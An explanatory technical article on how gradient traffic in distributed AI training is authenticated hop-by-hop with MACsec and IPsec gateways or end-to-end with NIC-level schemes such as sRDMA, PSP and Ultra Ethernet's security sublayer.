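# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end authentication of gradient messages in distributed training

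## How gradients travel between machines and what authentication adds

Training a large AI model takes more computation than any single machine can supply, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, usually GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a network at every training step. Much of that traffic consists of gradients, which are long lists of numbers giving the direction and size of the next adjustment to each model parameter. A sender authenticates a gradient message by attaching a short value that only a holder of a secret key could have produced, so that the receiver can detect changes made in transit. The protection depends heavily on whether engineers apply this check to one cable, to the stretch between two sites, or to the whole path between two running programs.

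In data-parallel training, the simplest arrangement, every training process (a running program that usually drives one accelerator) holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. A 2026 Red Hat tutorial gives the example of 1,000 sentences and two GPUs, with the first 500 sentences going to one GPU and the rest to the other. Each process computes a gradient, its update, from its share. An operation called all-reduce then adds the updates from all processes and returns the sum to each one. Each process derives the same adjustment from this sum, so the copies of the model stay identical. Every process also has a number within the job, called its rank, which the software uses to determine what each process sends and to which process.

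An attacker can exploit that shared sum. Suppose two processes compute 3 and 5 for some parameter, so that both should receive 8. If a device changes the 5 to 50 in transit to the process that adds them, both receive 53. Training continues, and comparing the two copies afterwards does not reveal the change because they still match.

### The path of one packet

Accelerators in the same machine, or in a tightly coupled group of machines, communicate over their own network. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, this network moves 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU, according to *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026). Traffic to the rest of the cluster leaves through network interface cards (NICs). Each machine has up to eight NICs at 400 gigabits per second each, for a maximum total of 3.2 terabits per second. Switches, routers and gateways can access only the traffic that leaves through these cards.

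According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), data travels between two machines from GPU memory over PCIe (the bus that connects a machine's components) to the local NIC, across the network to the remote NIC, and over PCIe again into the remote GPU memory. This outline leaves out much of the network path when the two machines are at different sites.

The packet starts as a run of gradient values in accelerator memory, where the training process, the host's driver software, and the network interface card (NIC) can all write. With NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA, the NIC's copying engine accesses mapped regions of GPU memory directly, bypassing the host's processor and memory, according to *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025). Without it, software first copies the values into host memory, where the operating system and every privileged program can also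 change them.

The NIC cuts the values into packets, adds headers and keeps the packets in its own buffers until they leave. Programmable cards (DPUs), which have their own processors and operating system, may hold more than packets. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) describes a design that sets aside a shadow buffer in the card's memory for each region of host memory the application registers. The payload passes through this buffer, and Linux on the card builds the packets from it, so whoever controls the card's operating system can edit a gradient before it is put into packets.

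The packet goes from the card to a leaf switch, which serves a group of machines, and then to a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches. Both switches hold the packet in buffer memory on its way to an output port. Some switches can also change a packet's contents. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) programmed a Tofino switch to encrypt the payloads of RDMA packets. Every 16 bytes took ten passes through the switch's pipeline, and throughput reached only 1.9 gigabits per second. A switch that can encrypt a payload this way can also alter a few bytes of it.

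A packet for another site goes on to the gateway, the router or appliance at the sending site's edge, which may encrypt it for the journey with MACsec or IPsec, two standards for protecting network traffic. Until it does so, the gateway holds the packet unencrypted. Traffic between sites is now an ordinary part of large-scale training. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network between the company's AI sites and more than 120,000 miles of new fibre laid in a year, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports one training job. The fibre stores nothing that anyone could edit, but optical equipment along it turns the light back into bits at some points. Acknowledgments take much longer to return over a long-haul link, a problem that *MatchRDMA* (2026) addresses. The sender has to keep the original values in place until the acknowledgments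 arrive, in case it must resend the values.

At the far site the packet passes through the same devices in reverse order: gateway, spine switch, leaf switch, NIC, PCIe, accelerator memory. It may also be diverted along the way. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that catches packets that congested switches would otherwise lose, holds them in separate buffers at the destination, and releases them once the congestion subsides. The mechanism cut the time per training iteration by up to 14 percent and required no change to the end machines or the training software. An operator can therefore add another writable memory to the path without the programs at either end detecting it.

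Not counting detours such as host memory, ten devices have held the packet in memory: two accelerators, two NICs, two leaf switches, two spine switches and two gateways.

### RDMA over Ethernet and its checksums

RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a NIC place data straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. It runs on InfiniBand, a network built for the purpose, or on Ethernet. The routable Ethernet version, RoCEv2, wraps each RDMA packet in ordinary UDP and IP headers so routers can forward it (*The Life of a Token*, 2026).

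A RoCEv2 packet that writes to remote memory begins with Ethernet, IP and UDP headers. A transport header follows, with a connection number and a packet sequence number, and then a header with the target address and a memory key. The payload and two checksums come last. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes how the receiving NIC handles the packet. The NIC verifies the checksums, looks up the connection by its number and the sender's address, compares the sequence number with its own counter, and confirms that the memory key permits access to the target address. It then writes the payload into memory.

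RDMA's memory key is a 32-bit access token, not a cryptographic key. It travels unencrypted in the packet, next to the connection number and the sequence number. A device on the path can read all three and change the payload without altering them. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) calls such tokens a weak form of protection, and *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that RDMA's built-in mechanisms fail against attackers both in the network and on the end machines.

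Each packet carries two checksums. The outer one, Ethernet's frame check sequence (FCS), is valid for only one hop between routers, because a router changes the headers when it forwards a packet and computes a new FCS. The source computes the inner one, the invariant cyclic redundancy check (ICRC), over all the fields that switches and routers do not alter, so it stays valid all the way to the destination port (Shanley, 2002, *InfiniBand Network Architecture*). The ICRC therefore already runs from NIC to NIC, but computing it requires no secret key.

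The code makes this plain. In the Linux kernel's *rxe icrc.c*, part of a software implementation of RoCEv2, the ICRC function starts from a published constant, overwrites the changeable header fields (time to live, for instance) with fixed values, and runs a standard CRC-32 over the result and the payload. To check a packet, the receiver runs the same function and compares. A device that has altered the payload can run it too and write the new result into the packet, and the receiver will find everything in order. The device does not even need to process the whole packet. For messages of equal length, with ⊕ as bitwise exclusive-or and 0 as the all-zero message,

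CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ CRC(d) ⊕ CRC(0).

A 32-bit CRC detects random damage well, because such damage has about one chance in four billion of leaving the checksum correct. It does not protect against deliberate changes, because a device that flips the bits in pattern d can work out from d alone which checksum bits to flip to match.

### What a key adds

A message authentication code (MAC) makes the check depend on a secret. Sender and receiver share a key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message; the receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Here is a version small enough to work by hand. The key is a pair of secret numbers, a = 37 and b = 58, the message is a single number m, and the tag is

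t = (a·m + b) mod 101.

For m = 12 this gives 502 mod 101 = 98, so the sender transmits 12 with the tag 98. A switch on the way changes the 12 to 13. The receiver computes 37·13 + 58 = 539, which is 34 modulo 101, and discards the message because the tag doesn't match. The switch could have recomputed a CRC to match the new number, but it can't compute the new tag without the key. All 101 possible tags for 13 are equally likely given what the switch has seen, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/101. Real tags are usually 16 bytes long, which allows 2^128 possible values.

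The toy scheme also breaks if the same key is used for two messages. Suppose an eavesdropper sees message 12 with tag 98 and message 13 with tag 34. Because the messages differ by 1, the difference between the tags is a: 34 − 98 = −64, which is 37 modulo 101. The eavesdropper can then calculate b and forge a valid tag for any message. Practical schemes prevent this with a nonce, a number that never repeats under the same key. AES-GCM, the algorithm in MACsec hardware, has much the same structure as the toy scheme, but uses a fresh b for every nonce.

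A nonce can be predictable and sent unencrypted as long as it never repeats (Taranov, 2021, *sRDMA*). RDMA's packet sequence number repeats too soon because it has only 24 bits, and a card that sends 200 million packets per second uses every value in about 80 milliseconds. A longer counter also helps against replay. A recorded packet still has a valid tag an hour later, so the receiver can reject it only by tracking which numbers it has already accepted.

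Authenticated encryption hides the message and produces a tag in one operation. The tag can also cover headers left unencrypted for switches to read. Encryption alone does not authenticate a message. Bångsbo and colleagues' Tofino switch, for example, encrypts without a tag, and their threat model excludes tampering and replay. If someone alters a block of that ciphertext, the receiver decrypts it to sixteen meaningless bytes and has no tag to check.

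With a MAC, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If a hundred processes share a key, a valid tag shows only that one of them produced the message. A digital signature identifies the sender, who signs with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but this method takes much more computation than a MAC. Neither method shows whether a gradient was computed honestly, so a training process that runs altered code will still attach valid tags or signatures to harmful updates.

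### The unauthenticated default

Ordinary applications get their authentication from TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, or from IPsec in the operating system's kernel. With RDMA, the application hands its work directly to the NIC, and the data never passes through the kernel's network software. Inavolu and Hasan point out that TLS, its in-kernel variant and in-kernel IPsec therefore do not cover RDMA traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) makes the more general point that bypassing the operating system also bypasses every security feature and access control in it. IPsec on the NIC or at a gateway can still cover RDMA traffic, because the packets pass through those devices.

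The training libraries do not make up for missing network security. PyTorch, a widely used framework, leaves protection entirely to the network. According to the *Security Policy* shipped with version 2.6.0, its distributed features are for internal communication only. For performance reasons, they include no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and run the workload they receive without checking it, so anyone with access to the network can execute code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch.

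NCCL, the NVIDIA library that performs all-reduce on many GPU clusters, does not encrypt network traffic by default, and NVIDIA makes the user responsible for supplying a secure network. According to its documentation, if the user builds NCCL with OpenSSL and gives every process the same secret of at least 32 bytes, NCCL uses that secret to authenticate TLS 1.3 connections. This option covers NCCL's own TCP sockets, which carry job setup and coordination, and also the gradients if the job sends them over TCP. It does not cover RDMA, NVLink, shared memory or plug-ins with their own transport. On a large cluster the gradients normally go over RDMA, so a job that uses the option can authenticate its setup and still exchange gradients without any cryptographic tag.

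Before two NICs can use RDMA, the programs on either side exchange connection numbers, sequence numbers, addresses and memory keys over TCP. This exchange is worth authenticating because an impostor who gets into it can join the job. Encrypting it helps much less, because the RDMA packets later carry connection numbers and memory keys in the clear.

A program also cannot simply add its own check to RDMA traffic. Taranov observes that the NIC carries out a one-sided RDMA request without involving the receiving machine's processor. The bytes are already in memory before any software there can inspect a tag, so any check by the training process has to happen after the write and before the process uses the data.

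### Where the protection ends

Every scheme for authenticating this traffic has a termination point, the device or program that checks the tag. After that check, the tag no longer protects the data from changes. In hop-by-hop authentication, each link or tunnel segment has its own key. A device between two segments checks the incoming tag, briefly holds the unprotected data, and computes a new tag for the next segment. If the device changes the data before computing the new tag, the altered version leaves with a valid tag. In end-to-end authentication, only the two communicating endpoints hold the key, so the devices in between forward the tag but cannot recompute it.

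The phrase "end-to-end" means little until somebody names the ends. For gradients there are four places where engineers can put the check:

| Termination point | What one tag covers | Where a change still goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Link port | One link, from one device to the next | Inside every switch, gateway, NIC and machine on the path |
| Site gateway | The stretch between two sites | In the gateways and everywhere inside both sites |
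| NIC | The whole network, from card to card | In the two cards, in host memory and in accelerator memory |
| Training process | The whole path, from program to program | In the sender's memory before tagging and the receiver's after checking |

The argument for putting the check in the training process predates machine learning on this scale. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be complete only with the help of the application at the ends of a communication system. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk, the copying software, the processor, its memory or the network could each corrupt the file, so a flawless network would remove only one of these dangers. The program must still read the file back from the second disk and compare its checksum with the original's. Once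 it does, the correctness of the result no longer depends on the network's own guarantee.

In one real case, a network at M.I.T. protected packets with a checksum on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made the network reliable. But the data had no protection while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input buffer to its output buffer. Every hop's checksum was still correct. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. If an intruder had controlled the gateway and each hop had used a MAC instead of a checksum, the swapped bytes would still have passed every check, because the gateway would have tagged them itself.

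"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives three security reasons for the application to handle encryption and authentication itself. First, if the network encrypts the data, the application must trust it to manage the keys. Second, the data is unencrypted as it enters the target machine and travels to the application. Third, the application must still check that the message is authentic. All three apply to a training job protected only by a pair of encrypting gateways.

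Lower-level checks are still useful, and Saltzer and colleagues allow them as a performance aid. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37 percent of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. An update can run to gigabytes, and with a single tag over all of it, one damaged packet would force the sender to resend the whole update. Checks on each link catch the damage where it happens, which also shows the operator which link to repair. Encryption by the network also keeps a carelessly written or misbehaving program from sending readable data out of the site, which the other programs can't ensure.

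Saltzer and colleagues presented the end-to-end argument as a guideline and warned that identifying the ends takes some care. Two people talking on a digital telephone line are better off with a slightly damaged packet than a late one, while a system that records the same speech for later listening should wait for the correct bits. The ends are also hard to identify in all-reduce. Each training process needs a sum over all ranks, and often another process or a switch has already done part of the adding. The process then receives a sum that none of the original senders wrote or tagged.

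## How MACsec and IPsec gateways protect each segment

A network operator can authenticate gradients without changing the training software, by protecting each segment of the path with its own key. The two usual standards are MACsec, which protects Ethernet frames and normally covers a single link, and IPsec, which protects IP packets and can cover a path through many routers. Either can stop tampering on the segment it covers, so where the operator installs it matters more than which one the operator chooses.

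### MACsec on one link

MACsec inserts a header into each Ethernet frame, optionally encrypts the contents, and appends an authentication tag. In the 802.1AE standard, IEEE (2018) calls the header a SecTAG and the authentication tag an integrity check value. The first name is confusing, because the SecTAG authenticates nothing by itself. A protected frame has this layout:

| Field | Bytes | Does the tag cover it? | Is it encrypted? |
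|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source Ethernet addresses | 12 | Yes | No |
| MACsec header (SecTAG) | 8 or 16 | Yes | No |
| Contents of the original frame | Varies | Yes | Optional |
| Authentication tag | 16 | – | No |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | No | No |

For a gradient packet, the contents are the IP, UDP and RDMA headers, the gradient values, and the ICRC, RDMA's own unkeyed checksum.

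The MACsec header starts with a two-byte type number that marks the frame as MACsec. The next byte holds control bits, including a two-bit number that selects the key, and the byte after it gives a length that matters only for short frames. A four-byte packet number follows. The header can also include eight bytes that identify the sending port, but a link with only two stations can usually omit them.

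To send a frame, the port takes the next packet number, builds the header, and runs AES-GCM over the addresses, header and contents with the current key and a 96-bit nonce. In the basic version, the nonce consists of the sender's 64-bit identifier and a 32-bit packet number. Fast links use 64-bit packet numbers but transmit only the lower 32 bits, and the receiver reconstructs the rest from frames it has already accepted. In decimal, for example, a receiver that last accepted 798 and now gets the final digits 03 would reconstruct 803. If the reconstructed number is wrong, the tag doesn't match and the receiver discards the frame.

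The receiving port is the MACsec termination point. It uses the header to find the right key. It rejects the frame if the packet number is too low, and otherwise recomputes the tag and compares it with the one in the frame. If they match, the port updates its record of packet numbers, removes the MACsec header and tag, and passes an ordinary Ethernet frame to the rest of the device.

The packet number check stops most replays, but it can miss replays of recent frames if the operator allows frames to arrive out of order. Suppose the port has accepted frame 5,000 and has a replay window of 100. It then accepts any valid frame numbered 4,901 or higher, and it doesn't record which of those have already arrived. An attacker who captured frame 4,950 can therefore get the port to accept it again. IEEE acknowledges that frames inside the window have no replay protection. With a window of zero, the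 port accepts only increasing numbers but drops every frame that arrives late. The gap probably matters little for gradients, because the destination NIC also compares RDMA sequence numbers and would detect such a recent duplicate.

### Traffic that MACsec leaves open

Settings can weaken MACsec more than the replay window does. The standard lets a port accept frames without a MACsec header, or count failed checks without discarding the frames, so that operators can introduce MACsec gradually. While a port accepts untagged frames, an attacker on the cable can send one instead of forging a tag. Only the strict setting prevents this. Red Hat's Linux example, published in 2016, has strict checking on and replay protection off.

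Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells private connections between a customer's router and its own network, with MACsec as an option. According to AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, new connections with MACsec start in a mode that sends traffic unencrypted if the two routers fail to agree on keys. A stricter mode sends nothing in that case. However, AWS switches a connection from the strict mode to the first mode if it removes the connection's last key, for example after the customer has scheduled the stored key for deletion. It does this to avoid a sudden loss of packets. An operator who relies on such a link for integrity should therefore monitor the mode as well as the keys.

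MACsec also leaves the Ethernet addresses and the length of each frame visible, so an eavesdropper can follow the timing of a training job even when the contents are encrypted. IEEE's *802.1AE* now includes a 2023 privacy amendment that can hide more of this information.

The control frames that Ethernet hardware uses for its own operation get no protection. RDMA over Ethernet commonly relies on one kind, priority-based flow control (PFC), to avoid losing packets. A device whose buffers are filling up sends a PFC frame that makes its neighbour pause. *Incorporating MACSec into PFC Headroom Calculation* (Congdon, Lv and colleagues, 2021) points out that these frames cross MACsec links between data centres in clear text and that an attacker could insert false ones. A false pause frame can stall a training job, though it can't change a gradient. IEEE's *P802.1Qdt* project is responsible for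 a fix. A request to extend the project describes the present rules for using PFC with MACsec as inconsistent and incomplete. The working group is expected to start balloting in July 2027 and to submit the standard for approval in March 2029.

### IPsec tunnels between gateways

IPsec protects packets at the IP layer, so routers along the way leave its authentication tags intact. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) specifies the format for the protected data. In tunnel mode, the sending gateway makes the complete IP packet, including its header, the payload of a new packet. The inner header keeps the addresses of the two NICs, while the outer header has those of the two gateways. Routers between the sites read only the outer header.

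Before any packets flow, the gateways set up a security association, a record of the keys, algorithms and options for traffic in one direction. Two-way traffic needs a pair of them. A key agreement protocol usually does this work, as another does for MACsec. Each ESP packet then has the following layout:

| Field | Bytes | Does the tag cover it? | Is it encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer IP header, from gateway to gateway | 20 or more | No | No |
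| Security parameters index | 4 | Yes | No |
| Sequence number | 4 | Yes | No |
| Complete inner IP packet, from NIC to NIC | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Padding and two trailer fields | 2 or more | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication tag | Usually 16 | – | No |

(Depending on the algorithm, a short nonce field may come before the inner packet.)

The receiving gateway uses the security parameters index to look up the security association, which contains the key. It checks the sequence number, verifies the tag, decrypts the inner packet and forwards it to the destination NIC as an ordinary packet. If the tag is wrong, the gateway must discard the packet. Kent also recommends recording the time, addresses and sequence number in an audit log, so that the operator has a record of attempted tampering.

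ESP handles replays more strictly than MACsec. With Kent's default window of 64 packets, a gateway that has verified packet 5,000 rejects everything below 4,937. Inside the window, it records which packets it has received, so it accepts packet 4,950 once and rejects a second copy. A window this small suits slow links, but at 400 gigabits per second, 64 packets of about 4,200 bytes pass in roughly five microseconds, and the gateway would discard a genuine packet that fell further behind than that. Kent therefore advises a larger window at high speeds but doesn't give a figure.

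Using IPsec does not guarantee replay protection or authentication. Kent's specification lets a receiver turn off replay checks. It also permits associations that encrypt without authenticating, with a warning that this generally defends only against passive attackers. An operator who wants to protect gradients against alteration has to confirm that the association includes integrity protection.

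### One packet from site A to site B

Suppose a NIC at site A sends a gradient packet to a NIC at site B through a leaf switch, a spine switch and a gateway at each site. The path has seven links and six intermediate devices. The table shows which key protects each link under three arrangements. K1 to K7 are MACsec keys for individual links, and KG is the IPsec key that the gateways share for traffic in this direction.

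| Part of the path | (a) MACsec on every link | (b) MACsec on the long-haul link only | (c) IPsec between gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC A to leaf switch A | K1 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Leaf switch A to spine switch A | K2 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Spine switch A to gateway A | K3 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Gateway A to gateway B | K4 | K4 | KG |
| Gateway B to spine switch B | K5 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
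| Spine switch B to leaf switch B | K6 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Leaf switch B to NIC B | K7 | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Inside each of the six devices | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |

In arrangement (a), NIC A computes a tag with K1. Leaf switch A checks it, removes it and holds the packet in plaintext while it looks up the next hop. It writes new Ethernet addresses on the frame, computes a new tag with K2 and sends it on. Every later device does the same with its own pair of keys, so the packet receives seven tags and loses each one at the next port. NIC B checks the last tag, which leaf switch B made, so it can verify that the frame came unaltered from leaf switch B but can't tell from the tag what happened to the packet earlier.

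In (b) and (c), the packet travels through site A without a tag. Gateway A then protects whatever arrives, and gateway B removes the protection before forwarding the packet. The last two columns, one for MACsec and the other for IPsec, differ only in the name of the key.

An attacker could splice a device into the cable between leaf switch A and spine switch A and change a gradient value from 5 to 50. Under (a), the spine switch discards the frame because the device doesn't have K2. Under (b) and (c), the device only has to correct the unkeyed checksums, and gateway A then encrypts and authenticates the altered value. All three arrangements stop the same device on the long-haul link, but none of them stops a change made inside leaf switch A.

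The two gateway arrangements are no longer equivalent if a telecom company's router sits halfway along the long-haul route. A MACsec link ends at that router, so (b) now needs two keys, and the packet is in plaintext while the router forwards it. In (c), the router forwards the IPsec packet but cannot read it or make a valid tag for it. MACsec can also cross a carrier's equipment if the carrier forwards Ethernet frames, but not if it routes IP packets. IEEE provides for encryption devices that communicate across a carrier's Ethernet network as if it were a single link.

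### Why placement matters more than protocol

Kent allows IPsec to run between two hosts or between a host and a gateway, as well as between two gateways. Two hosts can use transport mode, which keeps the original IP header and places the ESP fields after it. If hosts A and B in the example used this mode, the six devices between them would forward a tag that none of them could recompute. The packet format would be almost the same as in (c), but the protection would be end-to-end between the hosts. With RDMA, the NICs would have to do the cryptography, since gradient packets bypass the operating system's IPsec software.

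MACsec's protection similarly depends on where it ends. Red Hat describes a local network in which the switch doesn't support MACsec but forwards protected frames unchanged, so the protection runs from one host to the other. If the operator installs a switch that supports MACsec and turns it on at the ports, each host's protection ends at the switch, which leaves the hosts less protected against the switch itself. Forwarding protected frames unchanged works only within one Ethernet network. A router needs to read the IP header, which MACsec encrypts, so MACsec has to end at the router.

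This limit matters for a design that Inavolu and Hasan presented at the NetDev conference in 2026, which adds MACsec to RDMA traffic inside a programmable network card (DPU). The training program sends its RDMA requests to a host driver that looks like an ordinary RDMA device. Linux on the card builds the packets from the copy of the data in the card's memory and sends them to a MACsec interface. A hardware block next to the network port then encrypts and tags them with AES-GCM.

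The gradient is therefore in plaintext in the host's memory, on the PCIe bus, and in the card's buffers and operating system. The tag protects it only from the card's port onward. On a cluster where the leaf switches route IP packets, or run MACsec on their own ports, that protection ends at the first switch, as K1 does in arrangement (a). Moving MACsec from a gateway to a DPU protects the first cable but not the path beyond it.

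Inavolu and Hasan list a passive tap, a rogue switch and another tenant as threats to unencrypted RDMA traffic. Their design protects against the tap, but it protects against a rogue switch only if the switch forwards frames without holding a key, as a plain Ethernet switch between two DPUs does. A rogue switch at one end of the MACsec link can read and change all the traffic that passes through it.

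The scheduling may be the most useful part of the design. Each machine in the cluster reports whether its network devices support RDMA and MACsec. If a job requests both, Kubernetes, the software that assigns jobs to machines, places it only where such a device is available. This makes it harder to start a training process on an unprotected link by mistake. The job can use an unmodified RDMA program. Inavolu and Hasan say the encryption runs at line rate, the full speed of the port, but they give no measured speeds.

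### Routers with built-in encryption

Operators can encrypt the links between sites using routers whose main chip has encryption built in. Two chips announced in 2025 are designed for AI training across several data centres, but the only information about their performance comes from the vendors.

Broadcom says its Jericho4 chip supports MACsec at full speed on every port (Computer Weekly, *Broadcom unveils Jericho4 for distributed AI networking across datacentres*). The company also says the chip carries RDMA over Ethernet across more than 100 kilometres without losing packets to congestion, and can combine four 800-gigabit links into one 3.2-terabit-per-second port. Nokia uses the chip in a line of routers.

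Cisco (2025) lists MACsec and IPsec at line rate for its Silicon One P200, a routing chip with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, or 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. A gateway built on it could therefore run arrangement (b) or (c). The data sheet doesn't give the packet sizes or the number of tunnels at which the IPsec claim holds, so a buyer would want to test IPsec throughput while varying both.

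Both chips have deep buffers, because a long link needs room for packets that arrive faster than the next link can take them. MACsec works at the ports, so packets waiting in those buffers have lost the incoming link's tag and do not yet have the outgoing link's. A router with more buffer memory can therefore hold more unprotected gradient data at once.

An operator who rents capacity has less control over where the segments begin and end. On the Amazon service, MACsec covers only the connection between the customer's router and the AWS device at the connection site, at speeds of up to 400 gigabits per second. AWS encrypts the traffic separately from there to the data centres and states that MACsec does not provide end-to-end encryption across several segments. The customer must therefore trust the AWS device between the two segments, which handles the data in plaintext.

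### The case for protecting segments

The strongest practical reason for this approach is that the training job does not have to change, since, as Red Hat notes, applications need no modification to use either MACsec or IPsec. Developers can replace the training framework, the communication library or the accelerators, and the links stay protected. PyTorch leaves network security to the operator and NCCL's encryption option does not cover RDMA, so protection that works underneath both fills a gap.

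MACsec and IPsec also protect traffic that a check on gradients would miss. A training cluster exchanges setup messages, addresses, memory keys, checkpoints and monitoring data, and an attacker can do damage with most of these. MACsec protects all of this traffic on a given link, including the ARP and DHCP messages that machines use to find each other's addresses and obtain their own. IPsec can't protect ARP or DHCP messages, but a tunnel between gateways can carry all the IP traffic between two sites, whichever program sent it.

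Fibre outside the operator's buildings is hard to guard. In *New Requirements and Challenges of Network Link Security*, Cheng, Wang and Yang describe how an eavesdropper can bend an optical fibre until some light escapes, convert the light to an electrical signal, and analyse it. Encryption makes the captured data unreadable, and the tag lets the receiver detect packets altered by an inserted device. They also note that traditional data centres leave their internal traffic unprotected, and that cables and ports are exposed during maintenance and expansion. Both points are reasons to prefer arrangement (a) to the other two. They accept that MACsec meets the security needs of AI data centres but object to the delay it adds.

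Arrangement (a) also makes congestion control easier. Switches in an AI cluster read packet headers to spread traffic over several paths, and they set bits in the IP header to signal endpoints to slow down. Under arrangement (a), a switch can do both because it has access to the plaintext packet, and it then computes a new tag over the result. An end-to-end scheme has to leave those header fields readable and outside the tag so that switches can still do this. Access to the plaintext also lets a switch change a gradient, so an operator who wants this benefit has to trust the switch.

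MACsec also keeps the number of keys manageable. A MACsec port needs resources only for the stations on its own link, regardless of the network's size, whereas a scheme with a separate key for every pair of training processes would need almost half a million keys for 1,000 processes. Operators can introduce MACsec one link at a time, and technicians can use each port's counters of failed checks to identify which cable to inspect.

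All of this assumes that the devices between the links are honest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, which promotes security products from the chip designer Rambus, says that MACsec requires trusting every device in the chain and that IPsec has no built-in way to identify which workload traffic belongs to. Rambus has an interest in this conclusion because it sells hardware for both protocols and for a newer one it recommends adding, but the article's description of the limits agrees with the standards.

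The importance of the assumption depends on who controls the equipment. Congdon and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two secure facilities and a link across public land. If one company owns both facilities, restricts access to them and keeps its switches free of malicious code, an outsider can most easily reach the gradients on the public link, which is the part a pair of gateways protects. A company that trains on rented machines, or shares its switches with other tenants, has to place the same trust in devices it cannot inspect.

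## End-to-end authentication between network cards

In the earlier example, if only the two network cards hold the key, the six switches and gateways between them forward the tag like any other data. A compromised switch can still drop or delay the packet, but the receiving card rejects it if the gradient values have changed.

Storing the keys is the hard part, because a network card (NIC) in a large cluster may exchange packets with thousands of others and has little memory. Newer designs save memory by having the NIC calculate keys as it needs them, or by giving a group of NICs the same key, in which case a valid tag shows only that the sender is in the group.

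### sRDMA

In 2020, Taranov and colleagues published sRDMA, an extension to RDMA that puts a message authentication code (MAC) in the packet header. The NICs make and check the MAC themselves. An RDMA connection runs between two queue pairs, each made up of a send queue and a receive queue that a program sets up on its NIC. sRDMA gives each protected queue pair its own symmetric key.

The extension offers several levels of protection, according to Taranov's slides for the OpenFabrics Alliance. Header authentication prevents an attacker from redirecting a write to another memory address, but a switch could still change the gradient values in the payload. Packet authentication covers those values too, and is the minimum a training job needs. Payload encryption also hides them. The protected connections are a new type that can exist alongside ordinary ones, and the scheme can be adapted to both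 versions of RDMA over Ethernet.

Taranov and colleagues built sRDMA on programmable network adapters. If each connection has its own key, only the two ends of that connection can make a valid tag, but the number of keys grows with the number of connections.

### PSP

Google released the specification of its PSP protocol in 2022. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group that writes a networking standard for AI clusters, describes PSP as a simplification of IPsec. The simplification comes mainly from a key derivation function (KDF), which turns a secret and some public values into a new key. Someone who learns the new key can't use it to recover the secret.

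Suppose NIC A wants to send gradients to NIC B, which has a master key M. B picks an index number for the connection, say 712, and calculates

k = KDF(M, 712).

A receives k and its index, 712, over a channel that is already secure. It encrypts and tags its packets with k and writes the index in each header. When a packet arrives, B reads the index and calculates k again, so B only has to store M, however many NICs send to it. If NIC C has index 713, it holds a different key and can't calculate A's.

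The sender gets no such saving, because A has to store a key for every connection on which it sends. Each connection also needs a key exchange before data can flow. In a training job, nearly every NIC both sends and receives, so a card that sends to 10,000 others would still hold 10,000 keys. The consortium cites this problem as one of the main reasons for designing a new protocol.

### Secure domains in Ultra Ethernet

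Ultra Ethernet replaces the transport protocol of RoCEv2 but runs over ordinary IP networks. Its optional Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) encrypts and authenticates packets from NIC to NIC, and the consortium names sRDMA, PSP, IPsec and MACsec among the designs it drew on. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* that the specification calls the endpoint of the transport a fabric endpoint, which is roughly a NIC.

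In the threat model, every switch is untrusted. Only the part of each NIC that stores keys and does the cryptography is trusted, and TSS protection ends there. TSS doesn't define how gradients travel between the NIC and the host's memory, so Hoefler and colleagues suggest combining it with TDISP, a PCI Express security standard, to protect them on that path.

A secure domain is a group of NICs that share a 256-bit secret, the domain key. An operator can create one domain for each job or put several jobs in the same domain. A management service gives the members the key. Every protected packet has a 24-bit domain number in its TSS header, which the receiving NIC uses to look up the key. Another bit selects one of two stored keys, so members can change to a new key while packets protected with the old one are still arriving.

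TSS uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a 16-byte tag. The packet key comes from the domain key in one of three ways.

In **direct mode**, the NICs use the domain key itself to encrypt and tag packets. Every implementation must support this mode, while the other two are only recommended.

In **cluster mode**, each sender has its own packet key, which both ends derive from the domain key:

packet key = KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey ‖ source).

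Here ‖ concatenates values, and "U1" is a fixed label. The epoch is a number that the management service controls, and the source is the sender's IP address or an identifier that the service assigned to the sender. The rekey value consists of selected bits from the packet counter, so when those bits change, both NICs move to a new key without exchanging a message. In one of the specification's examples, the key changes about every four billion packets.

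Another example uses a sender at address 192.168.42.1. In hexadecimal, the epoch is 1DC0, the rekey value is 000074E5 and the address is C0A82A01, so the NIC feeds 1DC0000074E5C0A82A01 into the function along with the label and the domain key. The function runs AES-CMAC, a MAC algorithm, three times and gets 128 bits each time. Two of the results form the 256-bit packet key, and the third provides a mask for the nonce.

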